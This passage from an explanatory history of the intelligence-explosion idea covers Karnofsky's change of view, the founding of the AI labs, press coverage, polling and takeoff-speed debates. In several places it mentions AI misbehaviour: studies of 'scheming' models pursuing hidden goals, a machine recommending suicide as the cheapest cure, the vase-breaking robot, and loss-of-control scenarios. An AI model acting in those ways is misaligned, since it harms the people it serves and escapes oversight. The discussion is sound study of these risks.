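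Yudkowsky's reply focused on the word "report". Suppose the machine recommends a DNA sequence and says that it codes for a protein that cures cancer. No human can check this by reading the sequence, so people must either trust the machine or demand a plan they can understand. To meet that demand, the machine needs a model of what its users believe and a rule for choosing explanations, and a badly chosen rule makes it dangerous again. He borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds.

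Karnofsky and Tallinn were each partly right about the future. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, was close to the program Karnofsky had described, one that answered questions and left any action to its users. Within a few years, companies had connected the same kind of model to browsers and computer code so that it could act for people, because that was more useful, as Tallinn had predicted. Their argument depended less on an intelligence explosion than one might expect, because Karnofsky thought that software able to improve itself in the relevant way would probably already be good enough to use as a powerful tool.

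His remaining objection was to the explosion itself. He wrote that the value of work on friendliness depended heavily on a "discrete jump" to AGI, which he thought unlikely and for which he had seen no public argument. Without such a jump, he argued, specialised AI would change the world step by step and make any theory from 2012 obsolete. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. Muehlhauser answered that people assumed the institute's mission depended on a hard takeoff because of its name and the time Yudkowsky had spent arguing for one. He thought specialists were needed however AGI arrived, partly to work out which research would stay relevant.

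The complaints about the institute's performance were embarrassing. A theft in 2009 had cost it $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. Its staff published little and spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. They believed they were unusually rational but had no achievements that would convince an outsider. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money in a fund for later use, and thought that withholding donations would help even the institute's mission. Muehlhauser had read a draft and largely agreed with the criticism of the institute's past competence.

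Some supporters had argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, since so much was at stake. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leading figures did too. Muehlhauser wrote in his reply that the probability of a large impact was not tiny.

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology. The next month it renamed itself MIRI, dropping the word "Singularity", under which it had found most of its supporters.

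### Why he changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and gave away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That year he made AI risk a major priority. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, published by Open Philanthropy, is his account of how this happened.

In 2012 he had taken experts' silence as evidence against the institute's argument, reasoning that if it were any good, some prominent computer scientist would have endorsed it. Since almost none had, he supposed that they knew a strong counterargument and weren't bothering to state it, and he guessed that it resembled his point about tools. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on machine learning. As far as he could tell, their colleagues were not interested in the question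 or were afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing it.

In January 2014, Karnofsky still did not fully share MIRI's outlook. In a conversation recorded in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), he said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks and that it would be a mistake to care only about existential ones.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, thought Bostrom was saying much the same as MIRI but more clearly, and expected AI researchers to ignore the book or criticise it harshly. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a real problem in giving machines the right values. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him, and none of the AI researchers among the critics made his argument about tools. The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that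 the strong counterargument he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no academic field was responsible for the subject, and that it was not clear anyone had thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. He thought this might make agents easier to build than tools. Neural networks were much harder to inspect than the transparent programs he had pictured in 2012.

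These reasons do not include the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky's 2016 case for the new priority, discusses people misusing powerful AI and accidents in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. It mentions rapid and unexpected progress only as something that could make both worse. Karnofsky also focused on a broader category of AI than Good or Bostrom did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI that sped up one important science could qualify without being superintelligent. Karnofsky gave at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and wrote that without this view he would not have ranked the cause so high.

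Karnofsky, the largest donor in the field, entered it without accepting the premise he had attacked in 2012. Belief in an intelligence explosion still indirectly helped bring him there. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worked on AI safety for more than a decade because they took an explosion seriously, and he found them when he looked for people who had thought about the subject.

The grants that followed were much larger than any in the institute's early years. The table also includes Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute, which he announced days after the Puerto Rico conference. Nearly 300 research teams applied for a share, and the Future of Life Institute chose 37 in the first round. Open Philanthropy added about a million dollars.

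| Year | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | All donors | Singularity Institute (whole budget) | $0.54 million |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years |
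| 2024–25 | Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) | Groups working on transformative AI | More than $205 million |

In 2017, OpenAI, a company that was trying to build AGI, received eight times as much of the new money as MIRI, the organisation that had started the discussion.

### The founding of the AI companies

DeepMind has the closest connection to the early believers. Its co-founder Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Marcus Hutter. Most of it is a mathematical theory of intelligence, but Legg ends by arguing that people should prepare for superintelligent machines well before they seem imminent, because once they do, there will be too little time to think. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Legg has also said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* convinced him, around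 2001, that human-level AI could arrive by the late 2020s. Kurzweil's argument rests on the steady growth of computing power, so Legg's expectations came from an idea closer to smooth acceleration than to Good's intelligence explosion.

Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit that August. Hassabis has said he went partly to meet Thiel. He expected to get about a minute with him at a party at Thiel's house. He had read that Thiel played chess, so he used the time to talk about why the bishop and the knight are so well balanced. Thiel invited him back to pitch the company properly and became DeepMind's first major investor. Tallinn and Musk also invested.

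This supports part of Torres's claim that DeepMind came out of the movement. The Summit gave two unknown scientists access to one of the few investors willing to fund AGI research when most of the field avoided the term. But Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a games designer and a neuroscientist, and when he explains why he wanted to build AI, he starts with games and the brain. He might well have found the money elsewhere a little later.

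The evidence is more direct for OpenAI. In early 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts on machine intelligence. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had read on the subject. He wrote that self-improving software might seem to progress slowly for a long time and then improve suddenly, but that the change might also be gradual. His proposals for regulation included a rule that a person must approve each round of self-improvement. He thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei for reading drafts.

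In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had told CNBC in 2014 that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology. He has since said that he helped start OpenAI because Google, which by then owned DeepMind, had most of the talent, and its co-founder Larry Page did not seem worried about safety. OpenAI opened in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion.

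Founders have reasons to describe their motives as noble, and Musk was in dispute with OpenAI when he gave some of these accounts. Altman's posts are better evidence because he wrote them before OpenAI existed. In them, he took the possibility of an intelligence explosion from Bostrom and treated it as one of several reasons for alarm.

Amodei, by contrast, was sceptical of how the institute framed the problem, more so than anyone else on the 2011 phone call with Karnofsky and Tallinn. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked nothing like what they imagined, and that the actions they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. He suspected that the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to apply to whatever happened.

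Ten years later he and his sister Daniela left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. The company's published reasons depend heavily on scaling laws, which some of its founders had helped to discover. These laws describe how language models improve smoothly and predictably as developers add data and computing power. The founders expected AI to become extremely powerful soon because this trend had held, and their reasoning did not depend on a sudden loop of self-improvement. Tallinn, who believed in a hard takeoff, led the first round of investment.

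### Did the warning speed up the race?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The remark was partly a tease, since Yudkowsky had spent twenty years trying to prevent careless people from building AGI, but Altman was well placed to know why he had started OpenAI.

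This warning in particular might have encouraged people to build AI. If the first self-improving AI determines the future, and nobody can stop everyone else from trying to build it, then people who trust their own judgement have a strong motive to get there first. The Singularity Institute drew that conclusion before any company did. Karnofsky recalled that in its early years the staff seriously considered that they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of any other group. Altman used the same reasoning in his email to Musk, with Google as the careless rival.

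According to an article in Mint, this logic was present throughout the industry in 2025. Company leaders who feared the technology kept developing it because they were sure that others would if they stopped. They also thought that most of the benefits would go to whoever made the breakthrough. The article adds that the belief that recursive self-improvement would widen the best company's lead feeds the competition too. This is a fair description of how the companies behave, but the argument that others will continue if one side stops appears in every arms race and doesn't depend on Good's paragraph.

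The usual reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Google, Facebook and Baidu all set up large AI laboratories between 2011 and 2014. Karnofsky quoted a leading researcher's estimate that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the 1950s. Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's laboratory and then ran Baidu's, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's, both dismissed fears of superintelligence. The companies wanted better search, advertising and translation. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

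That reply is convincing against the claim that believers caused the boom in deep learning, but less so against the claim that they drove the pursuit of AGI. Google had the transformer first, but OpenAI built the series of ever-larger models that led to ChatGPT, whose release set off open competition. OpenAI's founders started it because they feared someone else would control superintelligence. The belief probably made the race start earlier and determined who some of the leading competitors were. Nobody can say how much earlier, because that depends on how soon Google or another company would have tried the same thing.

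### What brought people in

Some people had worried about intelligent machines without expecting an explosion, or without having heard of the Singularity Institute. Wiener gave his warning in 1960. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the danger in a 2004 book on catastrophes, apparently without drawing on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Neither man started an organisation or attracted people who made the problem their life's work. Belief in an explosion had an urgency that these warnings lacked, because it implied that a small group could make a decisive difference and that there might be no second chance.

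Later members often say they joined because of Yudkowsky's writing. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers call it formative, including his *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. These accounts are some evidence of influence, but nobody asks the people who read the same essays and went into another field. And the essays could have attracted someone to the subject, the style of reasoning or the other people involved.

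The timing of the growth suggests it had other causes as well. After nine years of arguing for an explosion, the Singularity Institute had a budget of about half a million dollars. The large sums arrived only after neural networks began to work in 2012, when powerful AI stopped looking like science fiction. But the companies that hired the first wave of deep-learning researchers did very little work on catastrophic risk. The growth required both the new technology and people who already had an explanation of why it might be dangerous. Bostrom's book came out in the middle of the boom, and its effect cannot be separated from that of the progress that made readers take it seriously.

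Effective altruism is harder to count as a separate cause. Karnofsky wrote that the subject had received attention largely because of people in that movement. He had met some of them in 2007, before the movement had a name, when they were reading *Overcoming Bias*. They included Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and Carl Shulman, who worked with it. They told him about Bostrom's argument that preventing extinction was the best way to do good, and named AI as an especially important case. Part of effective altruism therefore grew out of the community that already believed in an explosion. The movement added a much larger group of donors and graduates who were looking for neglected problems and could accept this one for their own reasons.

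### A field outside the universities

Because universities mostly ignored the subject, the people who cared about it built their own training programmes, forums and sources of money. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, is quoted in Transformer as saying that even later, academics were as wary of these people as of a missionary looking for converts. Expecting AGI soon also made academic habits seem too slow. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

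Transformer describes the drawbacks of the AI-safety community's close ties. Funders, company staff and independent researchers in London and the San Francisco area work together, and often live together or date. Alex Altair, who was recently hiring for a small research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Academics who study language complain that newcomers rediscover methods already in the literature.

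A team of researchers has compared studies of "scheming" AI systems, ones that pursue hidden goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The earlier scientists badly wanted the apes to talk and read too much into what they did. The scheming studies come from overlapping groups of researchers who all expect AGI soon, and who may likewise be too quick to see scheming in a model's behaviour. The team made this criticism because they take the danger seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

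Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the network that Transformer's article criticises. This conflict of interest would more likely make the article too kind than too harsh, so it is no reason to dismiss the criticism. But even the field's critics depend on the same donor, and more money from that donor will not solve that problem. Applications to MATS, one of the main programmes for training alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, so newcomers are no longer scarce. Many of them will still learn the subject from the existing community and look to the same few funders for their first grant.

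## How the press and the public received the idea

Few people who heard about superintelligent machines had read Good or Yudkowsky. They learned of the idea from magazines, bestsellers and famous scientists. These sources usually described the machines as powerful and dangerous, but only sometimes explained why their intelligence might rise suddenly.

### Joy and Kurzweil

Bill Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems and had developed an early version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in Wired magazine, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to hearing Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar in 1998 that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. It described people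 coming to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.

Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, whereas a small group might do enormous damage with the new technologies through knowledge alone. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that a robot species that made evolved copies of itself would then be a small step away. This is close to Good's argument, but Joy mainly feared machines multiplying, and an engineered germ with no intelligence worried him for the same reason.

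In his Wired essay, Bill Joy urged people to give up the most dangerous research, as the United States had given up developing biological weapons. Markoff (2000) noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, probably because change frightened them. Reason's *Joy, to the World* called the essay a "childish manifesto" and attributed much of the attention it received to Wired's talent for publicity.

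Joy's warning about technology got a kinder response from Wired's readers. The magazine printed replies from 85 of them, and *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to a discussion list whose members had been attacking Joy, complained that most were favourable. An editor chose those letters, so they aren't a representative sample, but they show that such a warning could find support even among a technology magazine's readers.

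Kurzweil's bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), was far more cheerful and predicted that people would merge with their machines by 2045. Kurzweil mentioned Good and considered human-level AI the most important development of the century, but he presented the singularity as the result of long-running exponential trends. He expected AI to reflect human values because it would be part of human society. His readers therefore heard more about accelerating technology and immortality than about a sudden explosion or extinction.

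Reviewers were divided over Kurzweil's book. In the New York Times, Janet Maslin called it "startling in scope and bravado" but thought much of it "pie in the sky". The physicist Paul Davies, writing in Nature, enjoyed the speculation but objected that exponential growth never lasts. That is a sound objection to Kurzweil's curves, but not to Good's argument. In the Boston Globe, Anthony Doerr found the book surprisingly persuasive, while his colleague Alex Beam compared it to the Christian Rapture. Such publicity was part of the background to the 2008–09 panel of AI researchers, which wanted to reassure the public.

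### The warnings of 2014

In May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, presented Good's argument to readers of the Independent in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp played a scientist with a superhuman digital mind, was in cinemas at the time. They wrote that "an explosive transition is possible" and, crediting Good, explained that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design. The argument took up one paragraph, between a discussion of autonomous weapons and a complaint that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks.

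Hawking repeated the point in December, when the BBC asked him about new software for the system he used to communicate. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that humans evolved too slowly to compete. The headline included only the claim about the end of mankind. The article also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chatbot Cleverbot and thought that people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". Neither man gave much of a reason for his view of how fast AI would advance, so readers had little basis for judging the claims beyond Hawking's fame.

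Musk's warnings were shorter and did not mention an intelligence explosion. In August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, explained the idea in one sentence, saying that an AI able to make itself smarter would quickly surpass people. He gave much more space to stories of wishes gone wrong, such as an email filter that stops computer viruses by killing everyone who might send one. Although his title refers to robots, neither of the tweets he quoted mentioned them.

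That October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported the comparison that made the headlines. It describes someone who calls up a power he can't control, and it doesn't depend on how quickly that power grows.

These endorsements helped make *Superintelligence* a surprise success. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that it had reached the top 25 of the New York Times list of nonfiction e-books, ahead of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The New Yorker found this curious for such a dense book. The weekly ranking doesn't show how many people bought the book or read its chapter on the speed of takeoff. Bill Gates wrote, "I highly recommend this book", and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson thought every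 intelligent person should read it, but recommending the book didn't commit either of them to any of Bostrom's conclusions. In his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Miles Brundage complained that people widely misrepresented both Bostrom and his endorsers.

### Extinction and prohibition

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement left out how AI might cause extinction, so people who disagreed about an intelligence explosion could all sign it. From the statement alone, the public could judge the claim only by who had signed it.

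*Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss extreme risks in public, describes how the question reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament that year. In November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had talked about intelligent machines eighty years earlier.

Superintelligence returned to the headlines in autumn 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September, and it was on the New York Times bestseller list by early October. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Signers included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement warned of dangers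 from lost jobs to extinction, but did not mention that AI might improve itself explosively.

The Brazilian magazine Exame looked back at these books in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. It judged that Yudkowsky and Soares's book had reached far more people than any earlier book on the subject. It called Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* (2015) an international bestseller that took the idea of AI as a break in civilisation well beyond Bostrom's audience. In Harari's account, people gradually lose their importance as algorithms make better decisions than they do. Exame also credited Barrat with inventing the concept of an intelligence explosion in 2013, although Good had described it in a 1965 paper.

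### What people told pollsters

Expecting superintelligence, fearing it and wanting to ban it are separate attitudes. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked about all three in a June 2018 survey for Bostrom's institute, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines better than the typical person at almost every economically relevant task, which is well short of superintelligence.

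- *Belief.* The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that such machines would exist within ten years.
- *Fear.* About 34 per cent expected the effects to be bad, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. About 26 per cent expected them to be good.
- *Limits.* About 31 per cent supported developing such machines and 27 per cent opposed it.

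The typical respondent expected much faster progress than most AI researchers did at the time, but the public was nearly evenly split on whether to go ahead.

Later polls found more worry, though their questions were different. In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 American adults whether AI posed risks to humanity, and 61 per cent agreed while 22 per cent disagreed. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and few people would reject the condition that AI be proven safe first. None of these questions was about whether AI would rapidly improve itself, so the answers can't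 show how many people believed in an intelligence explosion.

Campaigners came to doubt that extinction was a useful message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. They reasoned that people avoid thinking about death, can't easily connect extinction to their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth, which makes an intelligence explosion especially hard to picture. In tests with 1,063 respondents, concern rose more when messages described nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The team included people from campaign groups that wanted to mobilise the public, so the study tested which messages persuade people, not which danger is greater.

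### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics have feared that talk of extinction is too persuasive and draws attention away from the damage AI already does. In June 2023 an editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. A week later, the Washington Post quoted critics who thought the fear of extinction sounded closer to religion than research.

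*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In one version, the talk increases hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. The paper suggests more simply that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the new spending then made people more worried about extinction. It takes another version more seriously, in which executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. That could certainly distract from present harms, but executives can do it without mentioning extinction.

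Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

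Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the main effects of the headlines about existential risk. The last column gives the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
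|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
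| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, and in the first experiment they also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

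This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, but it covers only the immediate effect of reading five headlines. Years of alarming coverage might do more. Respondents could also rate both extinction and biased hiring software at nine out of ten, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill has to decide what goes in it, and a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible. Researchers would have to follow budgets and legislation to settle this, and they might find that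 some measures, such as outside inspection of AI companies, help with both kinds of harm.

### An official word

By 2026 people in government were using the vocabulary too. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the proposal, wanted development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year", so people in government did hear about a fast takeoff. Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

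In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping the same month, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, but China called it an AI dialogue in its statement. The meaning of "superintelligence" in these official titles was now far from Bostrom's definition. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, treats the word in Trump's speech as simply his alternative term for AI.

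Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word "superintelligence" in its older sense in November. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote in a post that Common Dreams reported. As in Good's argument, he expected coming models to automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability. He warned that people could lose control of a system a thousand times more capable than they were. Although Meta was trying to build such a system, he thought the industry should question the assumption that superintelligence was inevitable.

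Politicians who already wanted limits on AI took up the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. After Wang's post, Sanders repeated his call for a ban, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said action could not wait until 2027.

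Others were unimpressed. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow down Meta or asked the government to intervene. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein thought the real danger was the people who control the technology, and wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming". Governments can use AI for surveillance without superintelligence, as she feared, but that isn't evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive.

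An essay in Persuasion, replying to a proposal for an international ban, attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion more directly. Its author, who had worked with computers since the early days of programming, argued that programs have been writing programs for decades. Early programmers had to specify each operation. Later languages let them write one command that software translated into thousands of operations, and the author saw asking a chatbot for a program in plain English as the latest step. The author argued that a person still decides what the program should do, and that self-improvement, like nearly every other process, will eventually level off.

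The history shows that a program can write code without being on the verge of runaway self-improvement. The comparison fits less well when the AI also chooses which experiments to run and finds better ways to train its successor, because those tasks are part of a researcher's job rather than translation. Progress could also level off far above human ability, and the same is true of Benthall's limits.

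## Whether concern about AI needs an intelligence explosion

AI could do great harm even without an intelligence explosion. From about 2016, more and more researchers made the case for AI safety without assuming one. Some studied how ordinary machine-learning systems go wrong, and others described how people might lose control of AI over years or decades. If their arguments are sound, much of the concern that Yudkowsky and Bostrom started could persist even if people stopped believing in the explosion that first led the two of them to worry.

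### A robot and a vase

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote that much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal. They thought researchers did not need these scenarios to discuss accidents, and that using them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by their cause. Designers may give a system the wrong objective. They may know the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it, for instance because a person has to judge each case. Or the objective may be right, but the system does damage while still learning or when it meets conditions unlike those in its training.

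"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective doesn't mention vases. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage. They could instead penalise any change to the room from its starting state, but then the robot would try to stop people from changing anything. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Even this works badly when doing nothing is dangerous, such as when the robot is already carrying something heavy.

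Amodei and his co-authors also considered penalising a robot's influence, as measured by "empowerment", which is roughly how precisely the robot's choice of action determines what happens next. A robot that can only press or not press a button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes. A penalty on empowerment would therefore miss most of the danger.

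The robot that breaks a vase and Bostrom's paperclip maximizer have the same fault. Their objectives leave out something people care about, and they destroy it to do slightly better at their tasks. The problem is much easier to study with the robot, because engineers can build it, watch it break vases and try again, though a broken vase is not evidence that AI could kill everyone.

In Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei called Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking but said that researchers should for now keep to the kinds of system people had already built. His own interest came partly from smaller failures, such as speech recognisers that did very well on unaccented American speech and terribly on other accents. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which announced the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*,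 described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) found that several new research agendas had turned "lofty" problems about AGI into problems in machine learning. They also pointed out that AGI could bring social manipulation, new kinds of warfare and shifts in power even without a singularity.

Sarma and Hay (2017) wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion had not yet received adequate scientific scrutiny, but they still wanted to work on superintelligence. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, they proposed making mathematical software more reliable, as practice for a superintelligence that only answers questions. Their project did not require an intelligence explosion.

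People could therefore work on AI safety without believing in an intelligence explosion. Paul Christiano, who had helped write *Concrete Problems*, tried to answer the separate question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe without one.

### Slow takeoff

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts lists this test alongside Bostrom's definitions.

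Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3 per cent a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. Suppose that growth in successive years is 5, 10, 18, 25, 35, 60 and 110 per cent. Output more than doubles from the second year through the fifth, before it first doubles in a single year, so this takeoff is slow. If growth instead stayed at 3 per cent until a single year of 110 per cent, the takeoff would be fast.

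Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought people would have very powerful AI before they had incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems might raise growth to 50 per cent a year, and he thought it would probably take years to get from there to 100 per cent. Burden and colleagues report that he also argued that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first, especially when many people are trying to build it. They add that AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and found them rare. Like Hanson, Christiano thus expected many competing developers to make progress in small steps.

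"Slow" is misleading here, because a takeoff could pass Christiano's test and still take only a few years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares gradual progress to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

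The test also measures economic growth rather than progress in AI. If laws or habits kept firms from using new systems, output might grow at 3 per cent a year until an extremely powerful AI arrived. The takeoff would then count as fast, even if the technology had improved smoothly. By October 2026 world output had come nowhere near doubling in four years, but that would be true before either a fast or a slow takeoff.

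### Two ways to lose control gradually

Christiano thought a slow takeoff could still end in disaster. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he rejected the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and described two other scenarios.

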